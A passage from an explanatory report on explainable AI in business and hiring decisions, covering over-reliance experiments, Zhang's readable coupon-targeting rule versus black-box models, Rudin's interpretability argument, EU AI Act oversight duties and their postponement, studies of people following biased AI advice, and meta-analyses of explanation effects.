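Earlier research offers some support. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so those designs would score poorly at a firm that judged its software by user satisfaction. Bo and colleagues (2025), whom Marusich and colleagues cite, found that people took longer to decide under some other methods of discouraging over-reliance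 on language models. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve appropriate reliance.

Asking people for their own judgment first can also backfire if they become too attached to it, as Kotzian and colleagues argued about forecasts. The bread shop and Cologne experiments can't show how much this matters, because no group in them saw the advice first.

A newer experiment directly measured how the order of work affects people's attachment to their ideas. Market Business News' *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* reports that Lazar and colleagues asked 403 H&M employees for ideas on using shop space more sustainably. Some worked with GPT-4o throughout, some began with it and finished alone, and some began alone before using it. Employees felt more ownership of an idea when they had worked part of the time without AI, particularly if they had come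 up with the first idea themselves. The experiment did not measure whether the ideas were better. A sense of ownership is probably more useful to someone who has to promote an idea than to a screener who has to admit that her first impression was wrong.

The software could instead give reasons for and against each proposal. According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues propose testing this, as well as showing the model's uncertainty and inviting users to disagree. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that explanations arguing only for an answer increased false trust, while those arguing both for and against it led to the least. Nobody has yet tried this on the MIT Solve proposals, where the reasons would be harder to check than those for an answer that is simply right or wrong.

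MIT Solve has another safeguard that AI advice could weaken. Two screeners normally judge each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose that GPT-4 would reject a proposal on subjective grounds, and that two screeners decide independently at the average rates in the experiment. Without advice, the chance that both reject it, and so never discuss it, is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%. The chance rises to about 19% if both see the recommendation, and to about 31% if both also read the rationale. If only one screener saw GPT-4's advice, the chance would be about 13% even with the rationale, and MIT Solve would have an unaided judgment to compare with the advice.

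## Price promotions: the profit given up for a rule managers can read

In the cases so far, explanations helped or harmed by changing how people used a system's advice. Transparency can also cost money regardless of how people respond, because a model simple enough to read may make worse decisions. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Walter Zhang, 2025) estimated this cost for a retailer choosing which customers should get a coupon.

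The retailer, which sold mainly electronics, mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December 2003. The coupon raised December spending by an average of $2.68 per household. Zhang assumed a profit margin of 45% and postage of 37 cents, so a coupon pays for itself if it raises a household's spending by more than 0.37 / 0.45, or about 82 cents. Nobody can observe that increase for a single household, because no household both gets the coupon and doesn't, so a targeting policy has to predict it from past purchases.

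### A policy that fits in a sentence

Zhang calls a policy comprehensible if a sales representative could describe all of it to a customer in conversation. Such a policy is a sentence of yes-or-no conditions, usually no more than five, joined by words such as "and" and "or". The sentence has to be the policy itself. A SHAP explanation wouldn't qualify, because the firm would still be using the black-box model behind it.

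Zhang created the conditions by sorting about 150 measures of past behaviour into categories such as no, low or high spending. His best policy with three conditions selects two groups. One is customers who bought at least two items over the last two Christmas seasons, unless they spent $200 or more in spring over the same two years. The other is customers who bought something in last year's holiday promotion but spent less than the typical buyer. Zhang didn't test whether customers or staff understand rules written this way.

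Because the original mailing was random, he could estimate what any policy would have earned without running it. He used the households that the retailer happened to treat as the policy recommends. These are about half of all households, so each counts twice:

$$\text{profit per household} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\, a_i\, \pi_i$$

Here *n* is the number of households, *aᵢ* is 1 if the retailer's treatment of household *i* matched the policy and 0 if it didn't, and *πᵢ* is the profit from that household.

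With three conditions there are about 6.5 billion possible sentences, too many to try. Zhang's algorithm finds the best single condition, keeps it, adds the best second condition to go with it, and so on. This shortcut can miss the best sentence. With two conditions, where he could check every combination, the sentence it found came within a cent per household of the best one on the data used for the search.

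### Learning from sales or from the black box

A firm that already has a black-box model might instead look for the sentence that imitates it most closely. On the data used to choose the sentence, this approach can't earn more than Zhang's direct method, which picks the most profitable sentence of a given length. It will earn less if the sentence reproduces the black box's mistakes. For example, if a neural network wrongly predicts that back-to-school shoppers respond to coupons, a sentence chosen to imitate it may include these shoppers even if the sales data show that mailing to them loses money.

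On customers held back for testing, the direct sentence earned $2.80 per household and the imitation earned $2.59. The comparison somewhat favours the direct method because it learned from 80% of the data, while the imitation had to split the same 80% between training the network and choosing the sentence. The paper reports that the imitation earned 53 cents less than the black box, but the paper's profit figures imply a difference of 44 cents.

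### What the sentence cost

| Policy in Zhang's study | Profit per household | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that learns whom to mail | $3.03 | $0.24 |
| Neural network that first predicts each response | $2.92 | $0.28 |
| Three-condition sentence | $2.80 | $0.27 |
| Causal forest (an average of many decision trees) | $2.78 | $0.26 |
| Lasso (a linear formula with few inputs) | $2.70 | $0.27 |
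| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 | $0.23 |

Zhang reports that the one-sentence rule earned 23 cents less profit per household than the most profitable black-box model, which earned $3.03. This is a loss of 7.5%. Zhang's website lists the study as a working paper and gives an earlier version's estimate of 22 cents, or 7%.

For a firm with 10 million customers, a loss of 23 cents each would add up to $2.3 million per campaign. But the estimate is very uncertain, since the standard errors of both profits are larger than the gap between them. If the two estimates were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from the readable rule earning about 49 cents more per customer to it earning 93 cents less. The real interval is probably narrower, because Zhang tested both policies on the same households, but he didn't find a statistically significant difference either.

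The benchmark was also the best of four models on the test data, and the best result in such a comparison is often slightly inflated by chance. The one-sentence rule earned only 12 cents less than the second-best model and slightly more than the other two.

The one-sentence rule and the best network would each mail to about 18% of households, but only about a third of the households on each list would also be on the other. Zhang reports that the two policies agree on 75.9% of households. Two random mailing lists of the same size would agree on about 70%, mostly on households that neither would mail to.

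### Rudin's argument that readable models can match black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would expect two quite different mailing lists to produce similar profits. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as age or past purchases. She also rejects post hoc explanations of black boxes as a substitute for readable models, because an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would itself be a readable model, and the firm could use it instead.

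Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a reason to expect this. For many data sets, a large number of different models predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

Noise in the data makes this more likely. Two households with identical records may respond differently to a coupon, and no model can learn from the records which will respond. A complex model can fit such differences in its training data, but this doesn't help with new customers. In Zhang's study, the network's lead over the sentence was $1.09 per household on the customers both had learned from, but only 23 cents on new ones. Rudin accepts that complex models have a large advantage with images and language, where the input usually determines the right answer.

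One of her examples, from lending, is a competition that the credit-scoring company FICO ran to explain black-box models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that a single decision tree matched the accuracy of the black boxes on FICO's data, which the organisers had thought no readable model could do.

Zhang's study doesn't directly test Rudin's claim, because Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, which allows far more detail than a sentence. Rudin's case against black boxes is also strongest for high-stakes decisions such as bail. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), another paper she co-wrote, lists online advertising as a low-stakes use, and coupons seem closer to advertising than to bail.

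### Comparisons on other data

Much of the recent evidence concerns additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

$$\text{prediction} = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

A manager can look at the curve for spring spending, for example, and see how it raises or lowers the prediction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a modern version, the explainable boosting machine, as comparable in accuracy to leading black-box models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested it on health survey data, where it scored 0.843 and the best alternative scored 0.844. The boosting machine took a tenth of a second to make predictions for some 88,000 people, while one of the black boxes took about 19 minutes.

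Broader comparisons give more mixed results. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes tests on nearly 100 data sets. In almost 70% of them, including some on pricing and purchasing, a readable model was no less accurate than a black box, according to INSEAD Knowledge. It was less accurate in the rest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate by a limited margin. In accounting research, Hammann and Wouters (2025) still present a trade-off between accuracy and readability as the general rule.

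Black-box models for tabular data also keep improving. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that its model ranked first on eight benchmarks and beat TabPFN-3.5, a much newer version of one of the black boxes in the health survey comparison. An interpretable model that tied with last year's black boxes may not match newer ones.

### When a gap appears

A gap is likely when the effect of one input depends on another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where complex interactions dominate, though they stay competitive on small data sets. In the soft-drink example, the shop sells 100 crates in an ordinary week, 130 with a promotion, 110 with a holiday and 160 with both. If all four kinds of week are equally common, the best additive model predicts 95, 135, 115 and 155. Each prediction is off by five crates because the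 model cannot represent the 20 crates that a promotion and a holiday in the same week add beyond their separate effects.

A gap between black-box and readable models can also appear when a firm acts only on the cases a model ranks highest. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared models on two public-policy problems, finding students at risk of failing and finding expensive houses for tax inspectors to visit. The best black box and the best readable model differed by about a percentage point in overall accuracy on both problems. But inspectors could visit only a quarter of the houses. Of the quarter ranked highest by the best black box, 85% were actually expensive, compared with 78% for the best readable model. There was no such gap for students. A retailer that mails to 18% of its customers also depends on a model's top choices, so similar overall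 accuracy wouldn't guarantee similar profits.

Some apparent gaps result from a poor choice of readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable that outperformed simpler readable models on nearly all the data sets tested and matched the black boxes on two. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas were best at predicting amounts, but no method was consistently ahead for yes-or-no predictions. One inaccurate decision tree therefore doesn't show that a firm needs a black box.

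### Costs and benefits beyond accuracy

A readable model can make up for a small loss if it helps people find errors sooner. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Readable models helped the power engineers spot problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

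At Zhang's retailer, data errors would have to be large or frequent for the one-sentence rule to earn more than the black box. If an unnoticed error halved the black box's profit in a campaign, and staff using the rule would catch the same error at once, the black box would still earn more overall unless such errors affected more than about 15% of campaigns. Staff also won't always catch them. In the experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people with a clear model were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people with a black box. However, they were judging single predictions, whereas Rudin's engineers were helping to improve the whole model.

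Readable models aren't always easier to understand, either. Bell and colleagues tested 336 people who worked in education or property. On average, they were about as good at predicting a black box's output as a readable model's, and they found the readable models more confusing. Many of those who saw a decision tree assumed the input at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't.

A readable rule is worth more where the law requires a firm to give reasons, and Zhang expects customers might also value knowing how to qualify for a coupon. But customers could then hold back spring purchases to stay under the $200 limit, and competitors could learn which customers are profitable. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang also warns that simple rules can discriminate more than complex models, which can make finer distinctions between individuals.

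The 23-cent loss is also calculated on the assumption that managers don't change the mailing list. The loss could grow if they overrule a policy they can read, as allocators did at Tapestry. Suppose managers reject the one-sentence policy in half of all campaigns and send everyone a coupon instead, which earned $2.42 per household. Average profit would fall to $2.61, and the loss would rise from 23 to 42 cents compared with a black box that nobody overrules.

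Managers could also reduce the loss by overriding the rule. A manager who sees that the rule doesn't account for a rival shop opening nearby might send extra coupons to that area.

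## European law and the manager as overseer

Employers in the European Union that use AI to choose or assess staff will have less freedom than a retailer deciding whether a mailing rule that staff can read is worth 23 cents a household. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, classes many AI systems used for these purposes as high-risk. A person must oversee them, and in many firms that person will be a manager.

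Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In employment, they include screening applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A shift planner that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers should therefore fall under the rules, but one that only balances staff numbers might not. The list also includes rating a person's creditworthiness, but not forecasting stock or setting clearance prices.

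### What the manager is supposed to know and do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the firm that uses it. *Article 13* covers information for the deployer, *Article 14* human oversight, *Article 26* the deployer's duties and *Article 86* the right to an explanation. The European Commission publishes the current wording of each article.

Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and the data it uses. A recruiter might learn from the instructions that the ranking software is less accurate for applicants with career breaks.

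Most of this information describes the system as a whole. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable". A vendor could probably comply without providing SHAP values or counterfactuals, as long as managers could interpret the ranking in some other way. Leaving them out may not matter much, since demand planners predicted better after seeing just a list of the algorithm's inputs.

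Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the overseer understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system recommends. But the provider doesn't decide how many applications she has to read in an hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. It also doubts that authorities can easily enforce a duty concerning someone's awareness.

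Article 26 sets out the deploying firm's duties. The firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. It must also tell people, including job applicants, when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

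One overseer is enough for a hiring decision. The Act generally requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

Under Article 86, people who believe that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights have the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. If a recruiter chose among the top-ranked applicants, the explanation would also need to include the recruiter's own reasons, not only why the software ranked the applicants as it did.

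### Which rules apply in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. They explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment and credit assessment.

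| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Applies since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Information, oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for employment systems |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026, but depends on postponed rules |
| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
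| Quality Jobs Act | Commission still preparing its proposal |

Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date of August 2026 still stands. But the article's right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems to explain. Applicants may also not know that a firm used AI on them, because the duty to tell them was also postponed.

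Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling the unchanged model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer's ranking software has no such deadline.

The duty on AI literacy does apply, but it was weakened in July 2026. Firms originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they only have to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A firm could meet this duty and still have HR managers who misread their dashboards, as many did in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment.

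Data protection law offers some protection in the meantime. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, in principle, the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing (Playtech.ro, *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic*, 2026). A decision that a manager actually makes herself generally falls outside this rule. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. According to an AlgoSoc opinion piece, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR's own right to an explanation.

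### Platform workers and everyone else

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can also ask a person to review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

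A directive works through national laws, which only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted by 1 December. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. In the countries that missed the deadline, workers generally can't yet rely on the directive against a private platform.

A Greek bill would require platforms to disclose which data their systems use, the main parameters and the weight of each, according to Eleftheria Online's *Κεραμέως*. This resembles feature importance for a whole model. A courier could learn that late deliveries count for more than customer ratings, but not why her own account got fewer jobs last week.

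Most people managed by software don't work for platforms. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* cites an October survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU used AI or algorithmic management. It points out that the AI Act doesn't cover some of these tools because they don't meet its definition of AI. The nurse-scheduling prototype might be one of them, since it followed fixed rules.

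The Commission wants to cover such workplaces with a Quality Jobs Act. Its consultation with employers and unions ran until 28 September and included proposals to make automated decisions transparent and limit excessive monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* (2026). Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* reports that in early December the Commission was still preparing to present the proposal that month. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so employers will not have to comply soon.

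### Why a capable overseer might be enough

The AI Act relies heavily on the idea that an informed, competent person with the authority to override a system can prevent harm, and there is a good case for this. Suppose ranking software puts an applicant 40th because of a two-year gap in her employment. The recruiter knows from the instructions that the software handles gaps badly, reads in the application that the woman spent those years caring for her father, and invites her to an interview. If the problem recurs, the recruiter reports it, and the firm can suspend the system.

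The recruiter can be a useful overseer without being better than the software on average, if she has information that it lacks and notices when that information matters. People can do this in some settings. Zalando's category managers made some discounts that were worth keeping, and participants in Chan's lending experiment overrode the AI more often when they knew that it counted race or gender against borrowers.

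The Act also covers most of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. Article 26 gives her the power to change the outcome, Articles 13 and 14 provide knowledge, and awareness of automation bias should help with self-control. The remaining condition is that her intentions fit the job. Training might influence her intentions, but none of these articles covers what she should do when a fair decision is not the one her employer would prefer.

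### Experiments with biased advice

Three experiments tested human oversight, but none isolated the effect of explanations, so they are relevant to the overseer's role in general.

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). About 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some had a generic AI that discriminated, and others had one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

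The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the discriminatory one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice was discriminatory. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still had an effect. On this evidence, an employer that wants fair hiring gains more from choosing a fair system than from asking managers to correct an unfair one.

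In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests the problem lay partly in what participants were trying to achieve. A bank employee who thinks her job is to avoid bad loans may see no reason to override a recommendation to reject a reliable borrower, particularly if another applicant looks just as safe.

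Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested how far people would follow a racially biased AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. They typically chose three of five applicants for a job. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. The four qualified applicants' names and memberships of student or community groups indicated their race. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could set its preferences.

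Participants selected applicants from each group at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured no group. When the AI favoured a group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. They followed the AI whether it favoured White applicants or applicants who were not White. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were influenced by them in some circumstances.

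The design makes the bias very hard to notice from a single decision. Anyone who rejects the unqualified applicant has to choose two people from one group and one from the other. If the four remaining applicants are equally good, choosing both White applicants is as defensible as choosing both Black ones. The discrimination appears only across many decisions, and the recruiter sees them one at a time, so reading each application more carefully would not have helped much.

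Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the screening helped a little. It could make participants 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. Training under Article 26 might have a similar effect, though people who had just taken the test were probably more alert to race than a recruiter would be six months after a course.

All of these participants were free to overrule the AI, so a lack of formal authority can't explain the results. But the experiments did not test everything the Act prescribes. Article 13 may require the provider to disclose how well a system performs for particular groups, and a recruiter who had read that her software favoured White applicants might have behaved differently. Chan's result gives some reason to hope so. A vendor that knew its product had this bias would also have a strong reason to fix it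 before selling it, which would probably do more good than the warning.

### When better AI makes people less careful

Even fair advice can contain errors, and people may stop looking for them if they are rare. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for mathematical ability. The CVs came with scores from an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised the recruiters.

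Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each CV and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved over time. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which is a problem for an employer that hopes to satisfy Article 26 by appointing its most senior people.

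The task was an odd one for recruiters, because a CV reveals little about someone's mathematical ability. Even a careful reader may have had trouble telling when the AI was wrong. Recruiters might stay alert for longer if they could check a specific fact, such as whether an applicant holds a licence, as quickly as the Siemens workers could check a circuit board.

Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* that inattention is only part of the problem, because the rarer an AI's errors are, the more it costs a firm to motivate someone to review the AI's work carefully.

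A simplified version shows why. Reviewing an application properly costs the recruiter effort worth $c$ to her, and it catches every error. The AI is wrong with probability $p$. The firm can't observe her effort, only whether a decision turns out badly, so it pays her a bonus $b$ for each one that doesn't. If she reviews, she always gets the bonus, minus the effort. If she just clicks "accept", she still gets it whenever the AI happens to be right. Reviewing is worth her while only if

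$$b - c \ge (1-p)\,b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b \ge \frac{c}{p}$$

Say that a review costs her €1 of effort and that each uncaught error costs the firm €2,000.

| Invented example, per application | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed to make review worthwhile | €10 | €100 |
| Loss that review prevents | €200 | €20 |

With the worse AI, the firm pays €10 for careful review to avoid a loss of €200. With the better AI, it would have to pay €100 to avoid a loss of €20, so it goes without careful review and bears the loss. The firm is therefore €10 worse off per application with the better AI. A proper check takes only €1 of effort, but careful review is expensive because a careless reviewer would earn the bonus by luck almost as often as a careful one.

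The firm could instead fine the recruiter €100 for each error she misses, which would cost the firm nothing as long as she reviewed everything. Few employees would accept such a contract, and labour law often restricts fines. Many recruiters also take some pride in doing their work properly, so the real figures would be less extreme. But careful review is harder with many applications to get through, and the number tends to grow once a firm has bought software to speed up the work.

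Planting errors might be cheaper. If the firm added enough test applications with a known wrong recommendation to bring the share of errors back to 10%, a bonus of €10 would be enough again. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The firm would also know the right answer to each test because it wrote the test, whereas it rarely finds out that it rejected the wrong person in real hiring. The tests would take time, though, and would only train recruiters to catch the kinds of error that the firm had thought of.

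### Explanations for contestation and audit

Explanations may also be required for the sake of the person affected by the decision. A rejected applicant may need one to show that a decision was wrong, whether or not it helped the recruiter. According to an Austrian guide for businesses, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, an explanation is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. The three experiments ended when the professional had chosen, so they couldn't measure whether explanations helped anyone do this.

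There is some evidence that challenges uncover mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third had lost access to their account through an algorithm at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own reports and doesn't show whether an explanation helped them or whether they just complained until someone looked at the case.

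Courts and auditors can also look for patterns that an individual overseer may not see. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A supervisor reviewing one courier's record would have seen only a low score and a missed shift.

Suppose software shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of equally qualified female ones. A recruiter who handles ten of each will see about three men and two or three women on her list, and has no reason to suspect bias. An auditor with the logs for 1,000 men and 1,000 women will find that about 300 men and 240 women were shortlisted. If the software treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 times. The auditor can find the gap from the logs alone, but needs an explanation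 to find its source, such as a penalty for part-time work.

For an audit or a complaint, the explanation has to describe what decided the case. A fluent rationale that a language model wrote afterwards could lead an auditor to check the wrong input or convince an applicant that there are no grounds to object. The recruiter's account can be wrong too. If she accepted the ranking without reading the applications, an honest answer under Article 86 would have to say so, but she could easily copy the reasons on the screen instead. The logs could help reveal this, for example by showing that she approved 40 rankings in ten minutes. However, employers will have to keep them for only six months, and a firm that hires a few people a year may delete them before anyone has enough decisions to compare.

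## Pooled evidence on explanations in AI-assisted decisions

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average, which helps to show whether a case such as Tapestry or Siemens is typical. Because the experiments score performance on different scales, researchers first convert each result into a standardised difference:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

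The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means one group was 5 points more accurate on average. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference to either result, nor did telling people how confident the AI was.

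Who was better at the task mattered much more. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Where people were better alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people classified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a planner whose forecasts are worse than the software's may also be bad at choosing which of the software's forecasts to override.

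### Advice with and without an explanation

That analysis tests the effect of explanations only indirectly, because many of the results it compares, with and without explanations, come from different experiments with different tasks. Two other meta-analyses compare groups within the same experiment.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People who got AI advice with an explanation did better than people who got no advice (*g* = 0.59). They did only slightly better than people who got advice without an explanation (*g* = 0.07), and that difference could easily be due to chance.

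The effect of explanations varies widely around the small average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations could lower it by about 6 points or raise it by about 7. When Alufaisan and colleagues used decision rules to explain an AI's predictions about reoffending, people were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 63.9% without the rules. When van der Waa and colleagues used similar examples to explain advice on insulin doses, accuracy was 73%, up from 65% without the examples, though this comparison involved only 23 people.

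*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) tripled the number of articles to 27, with 7,706 participants. People performed 0.09 standard deviations better with explained advice than with unexplained advice, or about one percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points. This time the difference was statistically significant, but it was smaller in the better studies. It was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because they had excluded many participants, and 0.05 in studies with a low risk, where it was not significant.

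Haag found no significant difference between feature importance, counterfactuals and explanations by example, so a firm can't choose between them on this evidence. Most of the 68 comparisons gave similar results, and removing five unusual ones eliminated most of the variation that chance couldn't explain. Large effects in either direction may therefore be rarer than the 2022 analysis suggested. They still occur, as in the circuit-board inspections at Siemens, and the average of 0.09 is a poor guide to tasks where people can check the explanation for themselves.

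The newest pooled study, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and code the experiments, and they plan to keep updating the results. By 26 October, the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers.

| Pooled difference (*g*) | Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Haag, 2026 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
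|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.59 (explained advice) | 0.64 | 0.52 (explained advice) | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | – | −0.23 | – | −0.35 |
| Explained advice, compared with unexplained | 0.07 (not significant) | – | 0.09 | – |

In the 2026 analysis, unlike the 2024 one, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations (p = 0.002). But the gain is relative to people working alone, and the experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The result justifies more experiments with current models, but it doesn't overturn the direct comparisons.

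### How adherence can rise without accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier successes with explanations came from tasks where the AI was much better than people. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people copy it more often would have improved their accuracy.

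The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, not all of whom passed the screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

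On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The explanation made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The law-school questions showed the same pattern. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to be careful. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its low-confidence recommendations, but their decisions were no more accurate.

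An invented example shows how these effects cancel out. A manager and an AI each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and they disagree on 24. One of them must be right in each disagreement, and because their totals are equal, each is right in 12. Without an explanation, the manager accepts the AI's answer in six of the 12 cases where it is right and three of the 12 where it is wrong. An explanation raises both rates by 25 percentage points, to nine cases and six, so she gets three more decisions right and three more wrong.

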